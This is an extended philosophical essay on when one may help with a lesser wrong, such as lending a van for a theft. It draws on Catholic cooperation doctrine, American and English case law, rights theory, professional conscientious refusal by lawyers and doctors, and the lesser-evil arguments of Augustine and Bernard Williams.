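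According to *Sin, Cooperation in*, an encyclopedia entry, help is immediate when the helper takes part in the sinful act itself, proximate when it is closely connected with the act, like an anaesthetist's help with a sinful operation, and remote when the connection is looser. Ben would help immediately by carrying tools out of the shed, proximately by lending the van for the job, and remotely by selling Ana diesel. The closer his help is, the stronger the reason he needs to justify it. Rubio (2017), in *Cooperation with Evil Reconsidered*, reports that some early twentieth-century Catholic textbook writers thought immediate help was usually wrong even without a bad intention, with a few exceptions for duress or hardship.

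Physical distance from a wrong matters less than how directly one contributes to it. Bioethics in Brief's *Cooperation with Evil*, a 2022 guide from the Anscombe Bioethics Centre, gives the example of a company that supplies arms to a government that habitually fights unjust wars. The company is closely involved in those wars even if it operates from the other side of the world. A firm that sells plastics to the arms company is much less closely involved.

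Grisez thinks Liguori's test needs several corrections. The helper should compare his reason for helping with all his reasons for not helping, including those that don't depend on severity or closeness. For example, the neighbour might find out about the van and never trust Ben again. Ben should also consider how likely each bad effect is and how confident he is in his own judgement. The corrected test looks a lot like Ross's weighing of prima facie duties, and people can use it without accepting Catholic theology. Grisez also objects that Liguori does not explain how to compare the reasons, and Ross's account has the same problem.

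### An evening's goodwill or a livelihood

Four cases show how the severity of a wrong interacts with what one would lose by refusing to help. Ana wants to borrow Ben's van, either to steal the neighbour's tools or to kill the neighbour. If Ben refuses, either Ana will sulk for an evening or he will lose his livelihood, because she runs the delivery firm that gives him all his work. He wants neither crime to happen, and the van would help equally with both. Assume too that lending it would be only material cooperation, though Flannery might dispute this.

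We reuse the invented scores from Lepora and Goodin's formula, with a severity of 10 for the theft and 1,000 for the killing, and set closeness at 0.4. Multiplying severity by closeness gives the strength of Ben's reason to refuse. Suppose his reason to help has a strength of 1 if an evening's goodwill is at stake and 100 if his livelihood is.

| Ana's plan | What Ben would lose | Reason to help | Reason to refuse | Result |
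|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | An evening's goodwill | 1 | 4 | Must refuse |
| Killing | An evening's goodwill | 1 | 400 | Must refuse |
| Theft | His livelihood | 100 | 4 | May help |
| Killing | His livelihood | 100 | 400 | Must refuse |

If refusing would lose Ben only an evening's goodwill, he must refuse to help with the theft, since otherwise the neighbour would lose £500 worth of tools so that Ben could have a pleasant evening. He would have a far stronger reason to refuse to help with a killing, but the theft is already serious enough that he must refuse.

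When Ben's livelihood is at stake, whether he may help depends on how serious the wrong is. The test plausibly permits him to lend the van for the theft. Bioethics in Brief discusses a hospital cleaner who knows that doctors perform abortions, which the guide treats as evil, in an operating theatre he cleans. If he has no other work and his family would suffer greatly if he left, he may be justified in staying until he finds another job. Ben should likewise look for a way out, perhaps by warning the neighbour. He could also pay for the tools afterwards, which Aquinas would say he owed anyway.

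He could not pay the neighbour back for his life. The condemnation of Proposition 51 supports the same distinction, since the pope would not let a servant's fear of dismissal excuse his help with a rape.

The result for theft and livelihood is the least certain of the four. If the neighbour were a joiner who would lose his livelihood without the tools, Ben would be saving his own job by helping to destroy someone else's. On these numbers, the answer would change if the theft's severity rose above 250. Some people will also object that Ben may never pass his own losses on to an innocent person. That seems too strict, because a man may break a stranger's window to escape a fire and pay for it later, although losing one's work is less urgent than escaping a fire.

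In the original case, Ana offers Ben only her goodwill. Her comparison shows that he would need a much better reason to help with a murder, but he still doesn't have a good enough reason to help with a theft.

### Why formal cooperation is excluded

The table does not apply if Ben intends the theft. Grisez argues that a person's intention, above all, determines which moral act they perform. Someone who cooperates formally shares a bad intention with the wrongdoer. An intention is bad only if it is contrary to reason, so the helper's act is wrong in itself, and no further good purpose can justify it. The argument does not depend on how severe the wrong is.

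In a passage Flannery quotes, Liguori concluded from this that not even fear of death excuses someone who keeps watch so that a criminal can steal or kill more safely. But he called holding a thief's ladder morally indifferent, so his verdict depends heavily on which kind of cooperation an act is.

People can intend a wrong they dislike. Grisez imagines Christine, who manages a temp agency. A client will give her a contract only if she can supply hostesses who provide sexual services. She finds prostitution repugnant, but she arranges for an escort agency to send the women and passes on the bills. Grisez counts this as formal cooperation because Christine intends the escort agency to do its part as a means of winning the contract.

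This suggests a way to test Ben's intention. If Ana owed him £300 and he lent her the van so that she could steal enough to repay him, his plan would fail unless she stole something, which would put him in Christine's position. But if he lent it because she threatened to stop giving him work, his job would be safe once he handed over the keys, even if she then changed her mind about the theft.

Grisez's conclusion depends on the premise that nobody may intend a wrong, however small, for the sake of any good, however large. Ross's followers can reject this premise, and so can Lepora and Goodin, who think complicity is sometimes right on balance. All of them can still say that intending the theft makes helping harder to justify.

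### White lies and pocketed pens

When a wrong is small enough, almost any reason for material help might be proportionate. Suppose Ana asks to borrow Ben's phone to tell her aunt she loves a jumper she is about to give away, or asks him to pass her a pen from the office cupboard, which he knows she will take home. Taking the pen may not be wrong at all if their employer doesn't mind, as with Aquinas's needle. Even if the white lie is wrong, ordinary courtesy outweighs Ben's reason to refuse if the lie is as minor as taking a few screws.

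Ordinary life would be nearly impossible without an allowance like this. Grisez points out that grocers materially cooperate with gluttony and letter carriers with the use of pornography, and that many of them need their jobs to support their families. He also thinks people must pay their taxes even though some of the money supports nuclear deterrence, which he considers evil. A person who questioned every small favour would be tiresome and often mistaken, as Ben might be, since he probably doesn't know what Ana's aunt would want to hear.

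So in practice some wrongs are too minor to require refusal, but this doesn't depend on a special rule for trivial wrongs. Ben may help when his reason for helping outweighs the reason against it, and for a white lie, politeness could be a strong enough reason. He may still refuse to lend his phone if he hates lying.

Sometimes one should refuse to give even small help with a grave wrong. Flannery notes that some theologians let a servant carry food or other small presents to a prostitute for his master. Liguori disagreed, because the gifts encouraged the master's lust. Similarly, Ben should not pass Ana a pen if she wants it to forge a pensioner's will.

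The main objection to a lower limit is that the small wrongs it lets people help with add up. If 1,000 employees each take a 50p pen, their employer loses £500, as much as the neighbour would lose. Dominic Farrell discusses a similar worry about markets from the ethicist Albino Barrera, who thinks the traditional principle of cooperation doesn't explain how people who contribute only very slightly to a large harm can be complicit in it. Rubio's examples include shoppers who buy clothes from factories that overwork and underpay their staff. Like the textbook writers, she tolerates some cooperation with evil, but she also wants people to make practical efforts to resist it.

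The fact that small harms add up does not by itself defeat the case for a lower limit, because the benefits of small favours add up too. If each favour does 2 units of good and 1 unit of harm, 1,000 favours do 2,000 units of good and 1,000 of harm. The case fails only if something else goes wrong. For example, the harm might grow faster than the number of favours, as when nobody minds one pen missing from the office cupboard but the whole office is held up once all the pens are gone.

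Helping might also change the helper. In *Living a Christian Life*, Grisez warns that people who materially help their friends tend to start hoping that the wrongdoing will succeed, and so move into formal cooperation. Someone who agrees not to mention a colleague's late arrivals may be inventing excuses for her a few months later. Ben can reasonably lend his phone for one white lie, but if Ana asks every week, he should think about the whole practice and not just the next call.

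### Lauria's answering service

Criminal courts also have to decide when someone who knowingly helps with a small offence shares responsibility for it. Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service in California. He knew that some of his customers were prostitutes, and he had hired one who paid for 500 calls a month. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to commit prostitution, but the trial court dismissed the charge and an appeal court upheld the dismissal.

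In *People v. Lauria* (1967), Justice Fleming held that a supplier joins a criminal conspiracy only if he both knows about the crime and intends to further it. A court can sometimes infer that intent from the supplier's special interest in the crime. For example, he might charge criminals inflated prices, sell something with no honest use, such as marked cards, or sell far more than honest customers would need. The prosecution had no evidence that Lauria did any of these things.

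Fleming also thought a court could infer the intention from knowledge alone if the crime was serious enough. An answering service that knowingly took messages for heroin dealers might be liable, as might a petrol seller who knew a customer was making firebombs for terrorism. But he held that knowledge alone is not enough for misdemeanours, the less serious class of crimes in American law, and he left open whether it is enough for every felony, the more serious class.

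The severity of a crime is a strange guide to what someone intends. Lauria could have been just as indifferent to heroin dealing as he was to prostitution, and its greater severity would not show that he wanted it to happen. The rule makes more sense as a duty to stop helping. Fleming himself wrote that the duty to dissociate oneself from crime is "far stronger and more compelling" for felonies than for misdemeanours. If so, there is presumably some duty to dissociate oneself from misdemeanours too, even if courts don't enforce it.

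### Dresses, guns and drug dealers

Posner (1985), in *United States v. Fountain*, also made a helper's liability depend on the severity of the crime. Randy Gometz, a prisoner, had let another prisoner, Thomas Silverstein, pull a home-made knife from Gometz's waistband. Silverstein stabbed a guard 29 times and killed him. Federal courts generally required a helper to want the crime to succeed, a test from Judge Learned Hand. Gometz argued that there was too little evidence that he even knew why Silverstein wanted the knife.

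Posner compared a shopkeeper who sells dresses to a woman he knows is a prostitute with a gun dealer who sells a gun to a man who says he will use it to kill his mother-in-law. If the man does kill her, the dealer is guilty of aiding murder, but the shopkeeper is not guilty of aiding prostitution unless he meets Hand's test. Posner thought punishing the shopkeeper would achieve little, because prostitution was a minor crime and the woman could easily buy clothes from someone who didn't know her occupation. Punishing the dealer, however, could help deter a very serious crime. The court held that a person who supplies a murder weapon is guilty of aiding murder if he knows what it is for, and it upheld Gometz's conviction.

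New York has a separate offence, criminal facilitation, for people who help someone commit a crime without sharing that person's intention. The helper must believe he is probably aiding someone who intends to commit a crime, and must provide the means or opportunity to commit it. In most cases, his help must also contribute to an actual felony.

Fuld (1973), in *People v. Gordon*, applied these limits. Gordon told an undercover policeman where to buy drugs, and the policeman bought $20 worth of marijuana there. New York's highest court reversed Gordon's conviction. Possessing the drug was only a misdemeanour, so Gordon could not have facilitated a felony by the buyer. Nor had he facilitated one by the seller, who had never heard of the policeman and so could not yet have intended to sell to him. But Fuld accepted that the offence could cover a night watchman who looks away while his friend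 breaks into a warehouse.

The penalties also rise with severity. Under New York Penal Law's *Criminal facilitation in the fourth degree*, helping with an ordinary felony is a misdemeanour. Under *Criminal facilitation in the second degree*, helping with a class A felony, the gravest kind, is itself a felony. An adult who helps someone under sixteen can be guilty of facilitation whatever the crime, so New York's legislators evidently thought that help with misdemeanours was sometimes harmful.

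English law has no comparable threshold. Under the *Serious Crime Act 2007*, a person commits an offence if he does something capable of assisting a crime, believing that the crime will happen and that his act will assist it. If Ben lived in England, he would probably commit this offence by lending the van, even if Ana never went to the shed. He could face any penalty available for the theft, or life imprisonment if he had expected a murder instead.

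The Act includes a defence for people who can prove that they acted reasonably. To decide this, a court must consider how serious the expected crime was and what purpose the person claims to have had. This is close to the proportionate reason test. A helper whose livelihood is at stake could raise this defence, though he might not succeed. Ben would have much less chance if he had only wanted to avoid a quarrel.

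### Merchants who know that some customers will do wrong

Someone who foresees a crime is not necessarily an accomplice to it, even if the crime is very serious. Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, claiming that they had aided dealers whose illegal sales supplied drug cartels. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Justice Elena Kagan explained that an ordinary merchant is not liable merely because he knows that some of his goods will be misused. A federal statute protects gun makers from most such lawsuits, but her reasoning about aiding a crime drew on general criminal law.

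She contrasted the gun makers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that the Court had found guilty in 1943. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor between 5,000 and 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so this doctor was buying at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy also gave him special discounts and kept selling to him after officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

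The gun makers escaped liability even though the cartels' crimes included murder and kidnapping, because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had helped with, or shown that they had done more than sell their goods on the usual terms. A hardware shop is in a similar position if it knows that burglars will buy a few of its crowbars. Ben's position is different because he knows who plans to steal, from whom, and what the van is for.

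### Why legal help can still be wrong

The judges did not say that all lawful help is morally permissible. This matters if Ana argues that Ben may knowingly help with a small theft because Lauria could knowingly serve prostitutes. Kagan wrote that a failure to act will rarely count as aiding a crime "even if in some sense blameworthy". She called what Mexico had plausibly alleged about sales to offenders "a lesser wrong" that did not amount to aiding and abetting.

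Fleming's reasons were mostly about enforcement. He noted that concealing a felony can be a crime, but concealing a misdemeanour cannot. He feared that amateur law enforcement would disrupt everyday life if everyone had to act against petty offences. He also suggested that the authorities could license answering services, or that legislators could make it a crime to provide them in aid of prostitution, so he probably did not think such help was beyond criticism.

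His worry about amateur policing applies much more to reporting people than to refusing to help them. If Ben had to report every petty offence he heard about, he would cause investigations, quarrels and mistakes. He causes far less trouble by refusing to provide his van. So the worry may be a good reason not to punish people who keep quiet about a small theft, but it doesn't show that they may supply transport for it.

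Punishment also needs more justification than refusal. Prosecutors have to prove what a helper knew or intended, and a conviction can cost him far more than £500. Ben already knows why Ana wants the van, and he can refuse her without punishing anyone. He could oppose a law under which people would go to prison for lending a van to a petty thief and still think it would be wrong to lend his own.

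## Can anyone claim a right to be helped with a lesser wrong?

Ana could stop arguing about how bad theft is and say instead that the decision is hers. She could tell Ben that he is welcome to his opinions, but that he is imposing them on her by keeping his keys.

Ana could fairly complain that Ben was imposing his judgement on her if he locked her in the garage, because she would then have to act on it even if she disagreed. When he declines to lend her his van, she can still act on her own judgement. If he had to lend it whenever she saw nothing wrong with an errand, he would be acting on her judgement against his own, and he would have the stronger complaint.

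People can still impose their morality by refusing to help. Suppose Ben drives Ana's daughter to school every morning and says he will stop unless Ana gives up gambling. He has no objection to the school run, but is using her dependence on him to control a choice that has little to do with him. His refusal to lend the van is different because he would be helping with the theft itself.

### Waldron's right to do wrong

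Ana might reply that she has a right to decide for herself, even if she decides badly. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defended such rights in *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981). His examples include a lottery winner who gives nothing to charity and a man who works for an organisation with racist leanings. Both may be acting wrongly, but it would also be wrong for other people to force them to act differently.

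Pomona College's course notes on the article separate a weaker claim from a stronger one. The weaker claim is that people *can* have a right to do wrong. This is consistent, though it sounds contradictory, because it involves two judgements about different people. The lottery winner ought to give some of the money away, and the rest of us ought not to take it from him. Some philosophers try to avoid the puzzle by saying that the right, or the wrong, is only apparent, but Waldron thinks both are real.

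The stronger claim is that there *must* be rights to do wrong, because rights protect whole areas of choice. If a right to spend one's own money covered only good choices, other people could interfere with every bad one, and the owner would be free to choose only between options that nobody could criticise.

Even so, the right gives the lottery winner no reason to keep the money. He can cite it against someone who is trying to take the money from him, but it is a poor answer to a friend who asks why he is being so mean, and it gives that friend no reason to help him hide the money from his needy relatives.

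### Why the right does not include help

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld showed that most familiar rights combine several simpler ones, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as privileges, claims, powers and immunities. Privileges and claims are the two that matter here. A person has a *privilege* to do something if they have no duty not to do it. They have a *claim* on someone else if that person owes them a duty. If the lottery winner has a moral duty to give, he has no moral privilege to keep everything, but he still has a claim on other people to leave his money alone.

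A claim against interference requires everyone else to hold back, and Ben does that when he stays at home and keeps his keys. Ana would need a claim to assistance, which would require Ben in particular to do something for her with his own property. That claim would need some further basis, such as a promise or a job he had agreed to do.

*Rights to Do Wrong*, a set of class notes from Pomona College, records a student's objection that widens the gap. The student argued that Waldron had shown only that wrongdoers have a right against some kinds of interference. A man making racist remarks may have a right not to be bludgeoned, but other people are at liberty to talk over him. If so, he has no right to what he needs to succeed. Ben's case is easier because he is only declining to help, not drowning anyone out.

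The trip to the coast is a good test because Ana may have had a right to do wrong in that case. She was breaking a promise to have lunch with her brother, and Ben would have had no right to lock her in. But he could have refused to lend her his van that day too.

Ana doesn't even have a right to steal the tools without interference. If she did, the neighbour would wrong her by padlocking his shed. He may protect his right to the tools by physical means, and the police may enforce it. The fact that theft violates someone's rights wouldn't be enough to justify this, because Ana's brother also had a right to her company at lunch, and he couldn't drag her to the restaurant. Waldron's argument about areas of choice doesn't help Ana, because what happens to the tools is for the neighbour to decide.

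Ana keeps some rights while she is stealing. Nobody may shoot her to save a cordless drill. The low severity of theft limits what people may do to stop her, but it doesn't give her a right to use anyone's van.

### A lawful way to keep £500

Friends can usually refuse to help each other, but some helpers have a duty to serve. Suppose Ana owes a plumber £500 for work he did well. He has waited so long to sue that she can escape the debt by pointing out the delay in court. She can easily afford to pay, but she asks a lawyer to help her avoid paying. The plumber would lose as much as the neighbour would lose from the theft, and many people would think Ana was behaving nearly as badly, but what she wants to do is lawful.

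Pepper (1986), in *The Lawyer's Amoral Ethical Role*, argues that a lawyer should help with lesser wrongs that are lawful. The argument depends mainly on autonomy, equality and diversity. Laws give people ways to control their own lives, including contracts, wills and lawsuits. That control is good for them, but there are so many laws that most people need a lawyer to exercise it. A lawyer who refuses to help with something lawful therefore withholds what the law offers to everyone. On this view, the lawyer can draft a will for a parent who wants to disinherit a child over politics, even if the parent's reasons are petty.

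Warner (2021) summarises the political side of the argument in *The Role of Attorney Conscience*. Legislatures, courts and government agencies, unlike individual lawyers, are publicly accountable for the rules they make. If lawyers turned away lawful business because it offended them, they would add private prohibitions to the public ones. Pepper calls the result an oligarchy of lawyers. Well-connected clients would find a less scrupulous lawyer, perhaps for a higher fee, and others would go without help.

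American history gives this worry some support. *Subjective Feeling or Objective Standard?* (Kubota, 2022) quotes the legal scholar Robert Gordon, who says that lawyers' freedom to turn people away has encouraged them to take unpopular clients only when the clients are rich. African Americans under segregation and Communists in the 1950s had trouble finding lawyers. But lawyers in those cases were turning people away because of the group they belonged to. A lawyer who won't help Ana cheat her plumber could still gladly defend her if the police arrested her by mistake.

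Warner defends the amoral role but admits it has uncomfortable results. In one example, a lawyer represents a parent in a custody case. She knows that her client abuses drugs and keeps moving the child between unsafe homes, and that the child's aunt could offer a stable one. An amoral lawyer would still have to help the parent win.

### Lincoln's $600 case

Luban (1986), in *The Lysistratian Prerogative*, a reply to Pepper, cites a story about Abraham Lincoln's law practice. A man had a good legal claim to $600, but collecting it would have distressed a widow and her six children. Lincoln told him that some things legally right are not morally right. He declined the case and advised the man to try making $600 some other way.

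Luban argues that the value of autonomy doesn't make it good to help people with whatever they choose. It may be good that Ana can decide for herself whether to pay the plumber, but it doesn't follow that cheating him is good or that helping her cheat him is good. Luban draws an analogy with armed robbery, and invites readers who find this unfair because robbery is illegal to substitute something immoral but legal. Ben's van would certainly increase Ana's autonomy, but by the same argument, it doesn't follow that helping her with it would be good.

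Luban's title refers to Aristophanes' comedy *Lysistrata*, in which the women of Greece refuse to sleep with their husbands until the men end a war. Luban thinks that private people, including lawyers, may legitimately restrain one another informally by refusing to cooperate. Such obstacles are so common that we hardly notice them. A person often drops a scheme almost as soon as he thinks of it because he knows that nobody would go along with it, and nobody complains that his friends have usurped the legislature's powers. If people always helped each other with anything lawful, legislators would probably have to forbid much more.

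The two also disagree about equality. Pepper connects access to the law with first-class citizenship. Luban points out that Americans who can't afford legal help already lack first-class citizenship, so a duty to serve paying clients does little for them. But he adds that if second-class citizens lacked even their basic human rights, it would be immoral to take first-class citizenship away from the few who had it.

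Luban's reply is convincing when refusals are scattered, but less so when most lawyers refuse the same clients, because nobody else is allowed to practise law. If a carpenter won't build Ana a shelf, she can borrow a saw and build it herself, but if no lawyer will represent her, she may be helpless in court. How often most lawyers refuse the same client is a factual question, and the answer is probably different for a man who wants to avoid paying a plumber he owes than for a member of a hated minority.

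### What American lawyers may refuse

The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adapted, take something from both sides.

Rule 1.2(d) forbids a lawyer to help a client with conduct the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent, but allows the lawyer to discuss its legal consequences. So a lawyer could tell Ana what penalty she would face for taking the tools, but couldn't help her plan the theft. Pepper's lawyer would also refuse to help plan it, since Pepper defends help only within the law.

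This limit is less firm than it looks. Pepper worries that American lawyers learn to see the law as uncertain and easy to manipulate, so those who recognise no other limit are left without a clear one. Luban quotes a defence lawyer who would never report clients for planning crimes because, in the lawyer's view, nothing is a crime "until the government gets a conviction in court". Pepper's most promising remedy is a "moral dialogue", in which the lawyer talks to the client about whether the plan is right. After such a conversation, Ana might decide to pay the plumber without anyone having refused to help her.

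Under Rule 1.16(b)(4), a lawyer may withdraw if the client insists on doing something lawful that the lawyer considers repugnant. Wendel, in *Institutional and Individual Justification in Legal Ethics*, notes that this applies even when the withdrawal may seriously harm the client's interests. Before agreeing to act, an American lawyer has no enforceable duty to serve any particular client unless a court appoints them. Rule 6.2(c) lets a lawyer avoid even an appointment if the client or cause is so repugnant to the lawyer that they would probably represent the client badly.

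Kubota would strike the word "repugnant" from both rules. If the word refers to the lawyer's own feelings, any dislike can be an excuse to refuse. If it refers to an objective quality, it suggests there are people no lawyer should represent. Lawyers could still ask to be excused if they had a conflict of interest or were unable to do the work.

Charles Wolfram, whose work Kubota discusses, compares a lawyer's moral duty to represent repugnant clients with a duty to rescue someone in danger. That duty depends on factors such as how badly the client needs help, whether the lawyer is competent to give it, and who else might be harmed. Ana has a weak claim on this test because she stands to lose only £500, which she owes. A man charged with murder has a strong claim because the need for a lawyer grows with the seriousness of the charge. The wrong he may have committed is far graver than Ana's,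 but a lawyer who defends him at trial is not helping with the murder.

English barristers have less choice because their "cab-rank" rule requires them to take clients in the order they arrive, like taxis in a queue, although they can plead that they are too busy or that the client can't pay. Wendel explains that the rule is meant to stop people from blaming barristers for their clients' characters or deeds. According to a critical opinion piece from The Law Association of New Zealand, barristers leave the rule without effect when they sign a declaration refusing certain work on grounds of conscience, in a scheme that favours peaceful protesters.

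Wendel wants American lawyers to have some moral discretion but much less than people have in ordinary life. Wendel's reasoning comes from John Rawls's distinction between justifying a practice and justifying a move within it. A batter in baseball can argue that the game would be better with four strikes, but he can't ask for a fourth strike for himself. Likewise, people who disagree deeply about morality use the law to settle their disputes peacefully, and a lawyer who reopens those disputes with each client undermines that. Wendel keeps a little discretion because a profession that allowed none might attract only people without moral sensitivity.

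The comparison works better for a lawyer's existing clients than for prospective ones. A batter has to play by the rules he accepted, but the rules American lawyers have accepted let them turn clients away, so they have to answer for whom they take. A barrister can point to the cab-rank rule when people ask why she is acting for a polluter. An American lawyer who could have refused needs a better answer, and Wendel (2022) argues in *Lawyer Shaming* that lawyers are accountable for the clients they represent.

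### Doctors and referrals

Doctors and pharmacists sometimes refuse on grounds of conscience to provide lawful treatments, such as abortion or emergency contraception. In 2008, the philosopher Dan Brock defended a compromise under which a professional may refuse if she tells the patient about the treatment when it is medically relevant, refers the patient to someone willing to provide it, and doesn't place an unreasonable burden on the patient. Brock thought the duty to provide treatment belongs to the profession as a whole, so one member can refuse as long as the patient is still looked after.

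A village pharmacist could meet these conditions if a colleague at the next counter was willing to fill the prescription, but not if the nearest alternative was two hours away and the patient needed to take the drug that day.

Some objectors say that a referral is itself help. Ben would certainly be helping Ana if he kept his own keys but gave her the number of a cousin who had a van and was willing to help. Brock considered this objection and rejected it. The objectors seem right that a referral contributes something, and on Lepora and Goodin's formula even a small contribution brings some blame. But a doctor has a reason to refer that Ben would not have, because the patient is entitled to lawful care from a profession that controls access to it. A doctor can also limit her part by handing over the patient's records and leaving the patient and the new doctor to decide on the treatment.

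### Should graver objections get more room?

If a professional owes a service, it is reasonable to ask how serious her objection is before excusing her. Ben doesn't have to show that his objection is serious, because he owes Ana no service.

Morten Magelssen, a Norwegian medical ethicist, proposed in 2012 that society should accept a professional's refusal to provide a treatment when several conditions are all met. These include that providing the treatment would seriously violate one of the professional's deeply held convictions, that the objection has a plausible moral or religious rationale, and that the burden on the patient is acceptably small. More recently, the philosopher Tomasz Żuradzki has argued for a "moral threshold", under which objectors would have to give their reasons and institutions would excuse them only if those reasons were moral and sufficiently important. Żuradzki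 thinks that few refusals would pass, and that those would involve destroying or killing human organisms.

Under a threshold of this sort, a nurse who believed that an operation killed a person might be excused from assisting, but a pharmacist who thought that hair-loss tablets encouraged vanity would not be excused from supplying them. Ana's original argument, "You admit it's only a small wrong", is therefore reasonable when made to the pharmacist, because his customers depend on him and his job is to serve them.

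It is harder to say who should judge the severity. If hospitals go by what the objector believes, people with the most extreme beliefs will get the most freedom to refuse. But if they judge how serious the wrong really is, they have to take a side in the moral dispute they hoped to avoid. Magelssen's requirement of a plausible rationale falls between the two, and in practice hospitals would probably have to settle for something like it.

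Severity also makes Brock's compromise unstable. A pharmacist who thinks taking hair-loss tablets is a little vain will have no trouble sending customers to another pharmacy, but a doctor who thinks abortion is the killing of a child may find a referral intolerable. So the compromise best suits people with minor objections, though they have the weakest case for being excused. It may be better for the doctor to choose a specialty where patients don't ask for abortions.

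### When people disagree about the wrong

Ana and Ben agree that theft is wrong. Many disputed refusals concern acts that one side thinks are innocent.

Suppose Ben thinks eating meat is wrong, and Ana wants the van to fetch a pig for a hog roast. Since many thoughtful people disagree with him, Ben might put the chance that he is right at only one in five. Suppose too that the hog roast, if it is wrong at all, is as serious as the theft. With the invented figures used earlier for the theft (10 for severity and 0.4 for the closeness of the help), Ben's reason to refuse is 10 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.8, compared with 4 for the theft. This is less than the 1 assigned to an evening's goodwill, so he may lend the van to please Ana, though he may also refuse.

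Disagreement also affects who should decide. A town can't easily run a pharmacy if the medicines available depend on the morals of whoever is behind the counter that day. This is a good but not conclusive reason for professionals to provide lawful services they personally disapprove of. In the United States before the Civil War, slavery was lawful in many states, people disagreed bitterly about it, and federal law called on citizens to help catch those who had escaped. Citizens who refused were right, because when a wrong is that grave, neither the law nor the disagreement is enough to require anyone's help.

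A helper's position can matter more when the wrong is a lesser one. If Ben ran the only ferry to an island, he shouldn't turn Ana away because she was going there to avoid lunch with her brother. If he had promised her the van, knowing it was for the hog roast, he should have objected then, and not on the morning when forty guests were expecting dinner. Warner mentions a real case in which the law firm King & Spalding agreed to defend the Defense of Marriage Act and then withdrew. A senior partner resigned in protest.

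But a monopoly or a promise creates a claim only to the service itself. The only locksmith in town doesn't owe anyone help with a burglary. Suppose Ben owned the only van-hire firm in the county and Ana had paid in advance. She could insist on having the van to move a sofa, and probably to collect the pig. If she told him she wanted it for the neighbour's tools, he should keep the keys and refund her.

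## Should one help with a lesser wrong to prevent a greater one?

Ana has no right to the van, but she can still try to use Ben's own ranking to argue that he should help her. If he thinks theft is far less wrong than murder, he should prefer a theft to a murder, and so be willing to help with a theft when murder is the alternative. Suppose she has fallen out with the neighbour and tells Ben that she is going to kill the man tonight. Ben believes her, but he also thinks she would settle for stealing the neighbour's tools if she had a van to carry them in.

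Ben has accepted that if Ana is going to do one or the other, she should steal. That conditional obligation applies to Ana and doesn't settle what Ben may do to bring the theft about. He could commit the lesser wrong himself by stealing the tools for her in return for the neighbour's life, advise her to steal them, or assist her by lending the van. *Moral Purity and the Lesser Evil* points out that nobody in a morally perfect world would have to decide whether to do a lesser evil to prevent someone else's greater one.

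### Lot's daughters

In the Book of Genesis, a crowd of men in Sodom surrounds Lot's house and wants to rape his two guests. Lot offers the crowd his two daughters instead. Augustine discusses the story in *Against Lying* because readers might conclude that Lot acted rightly, since he was a just man. Augustine assumes, as few people would now, that raping the men would have been the greater evil, but he still thinks Lot should not have made the offer.

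His main argument is that there is no stopping point once we may commit smaller sins to keep others from greater ones. We could steal to prevent other people's sexual sins, commit sexual sins to prevent incest, and commit incest to prevent any impiety that seemed worse. We could also commit a sin to prevent several more of the same kind. Anyone with enough power could make us do almost anything by saying, "Unless you be wicked, I will be more wicked."

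Augustine thinks Lot should have done whatever he could for his guests short of committing a great crime himself. Lot would have been responsible for his offer but not for the crowd's crime, however much worse that crime was. In Augustine's view, fear had clouded Lot's judgement, just as anger clouded David's when he swore to kill a man named Nabal and later thought better of it. Augustine therefore thinks readers should not imitate everything good men do in the Bible.

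The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave a more general reason for caring whose wrong it is, in a passage quoted in First Things' *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect*. Christianity, she wrote, forbids some acts as bad in themselves. Suppose people were as answerable for the foreseen results of refusing as for what they do. Then if an innocent man would die unless Ben did something wicked, Ben would murder him by refusing. The prohibitions would then break down, and Ben could only weigh one evil against another.

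The rule that Augustine attacks never lets people do something worse than what they prevent. But it could permit any act, however terrible, because someone can threaten a worse one. A defender could limit the rule to allow theft and lying to prevent worse wrongs, but never rape or killing. Augustine would reject that version too, because he thinks theft and lying are always sins, a view Ross's followers don't share.

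Lot's offer is also a poor model for Ben's choice, because the daughters would have suffered a harm they would otherwise have escaped. Augustine considers the defence that Lot was using his authority as a father, as a master might offer his slaves for a beating to spare his guests. He says it would take too long to settle whether a master may do even that. Most people now would say that neither has that right.

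The neighbour's position is very different because Ben would be taking the tools to save the neighbour's own life. The neighbour would lose £500 but keep something he values far more, and he would almost certainly agree if Ben could ask him. Aquinas excused taking a needle because the owner presumably doesn't mind, and by the same reasoning Ben might not wrong the neighbour at all.

### Newman's farthing

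The theologian John Henry Newman refused to weigh even the smallest sin against any amount of suffering. His 1850 lecture *The Social State of Catholic Countries* addressed Anglicans who were reluctant to become Catholics because Catholic countries seemed backward. He replied that the Church cares more about souls than about railways or sanitation. It would rather everyone on earth starve in agony than one soul commit a single venial (less serious) sin or "steal one poor farthing without excuse". Mills (2020), in *It is Better for Sun and Moon to Drop from Heaven*, calls this one of Newman's most notorious lines and wishes it were untrue.

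Later in the lecture, Newman says that sins differ in gravity. So he holds an extreme version of Ben's combination of views, in which some sins are much worse than others but no earthly benefit could justify even the least of them. He can hold both views because he thinks the Church measures sin and worldly suffering on different scales.

But Newman compares sin with suffering, while Ana's threat requires comparing one sin with another. Murder would be a far graver sin than theft, so concern for Ana's soul might seem to favour the theft. To conclude that Ben may not steal the tools himself, we also need Augustine's claim that people must avoid their own sins even when this leaves others to commit worse ones. Newman's words "without excuse" may also allow an exception, since saving the owner's life is a strong excuse for taking the tools.

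### Jim and the captain

The best-known case against such strictness comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. Jim, on a botanical expedition, wanders into a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, picked at random, to discourage protests. The captain offers Jim the guest's privilege of killing one villager himself, and says the soldiers will then free the other nineteen. If Jim declines, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim cannot overpower the soldiers, and the villagers are begging him to accept.

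Augustine warned about this kind of threat, and he would tell Jim to decline. A utilitarian would tell Jim to shoot, because one death is better than twenty, and would think the answer obvious. Williams doubts that it is obvious. He thinks utilitarians leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do.

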